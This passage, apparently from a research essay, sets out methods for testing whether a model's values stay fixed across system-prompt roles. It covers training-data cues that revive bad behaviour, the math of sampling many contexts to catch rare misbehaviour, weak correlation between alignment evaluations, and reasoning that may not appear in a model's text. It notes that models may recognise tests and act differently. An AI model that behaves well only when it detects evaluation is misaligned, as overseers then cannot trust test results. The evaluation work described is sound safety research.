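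| Context | What should happen to the manner | What should happen to the decision |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | Default | Refuse |
| Pirate, tutor or clerk | Changes with the role | Refuse |
| Role that cares nothing for privacy | May change with the role | Refuse |
| Wording or format from training | Changes only if requested | Refuse |
| Credible evidence of a court order | Default | May change |

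The second row needs a check that the model's manner changed between roles. A model that ignores system prompts would also refuse in every role, so we couldn't learn from its refusals whether its values are separate from its style. The test also needs harmless requests in each role, because a model that refuses everything would have the same refusal rate in every role.

The test in the fourth row requires knowledge of the training data. Dubiński and colleagues could find the cues because they had chosen the data. For a commercial model, the developer would have to list the main tasks, formats and system prompts used in training and build test contexts from each. The test contexts should include prompts with the opposite meaning, since those sometimes brought the bad behaviour back too.

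Developers won't know every relevant cue, so they also need to sample contexts more broadly. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *q* of contexts, and gives a bad answer with probability *r* each time it is in one. If a tester samples *n* contexts at random and collects *k* answers in each, the chance of seeing no bad answer is

(1 − *q* + *q*(1 − *r*)^*k*)^*n*

Suppose *q* is 1% and *r* is 25%. The table shows three ways of spending a budget of 1,000 answers.

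| Contexts | Answers in each | Chance of missing the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 99% |
| 100 | 10 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 8% |

It is much better to spread the answers over many contexts, then collect more from any context that produces a bad answer. The contexts also have to differ substantially. A thousand rewordings of the helpful-assistant prompt would be closer to the first row than to the last. The results should include the worst contexts as well as the average, because the average in this example would be only 0.25%, which looks reassuring on its own.

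A model's score on one value doesn't reliably predict its scores on others. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models' scores on a large set of alignment evaluations and found an average rank correlation of only 0.107 between pairs of evaluations. The scores had some common structure, since one component explained 28.2% of the variance, but a model that does well on honesty could still do badly on accepting correction or protecting users. Each value needs to be tested with its own requests, preferably including some from real use, where a model is less likely to recognise a test.

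Testers may also need to look beyond written answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its text may not show which part of the context affected a decision. Comparing the model's activations under a role that changes the decision with those under a role that doesn't could help identify the cause.

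Finally, judging a training method takes several training runs. In the Hitler experiment, models that seemed equally well-behaved without a system prompt behaved very differently when given one. Repeating the tests after further fine-tuning would show whether the values last, since most models keep changing after the stage meant to shape their character.
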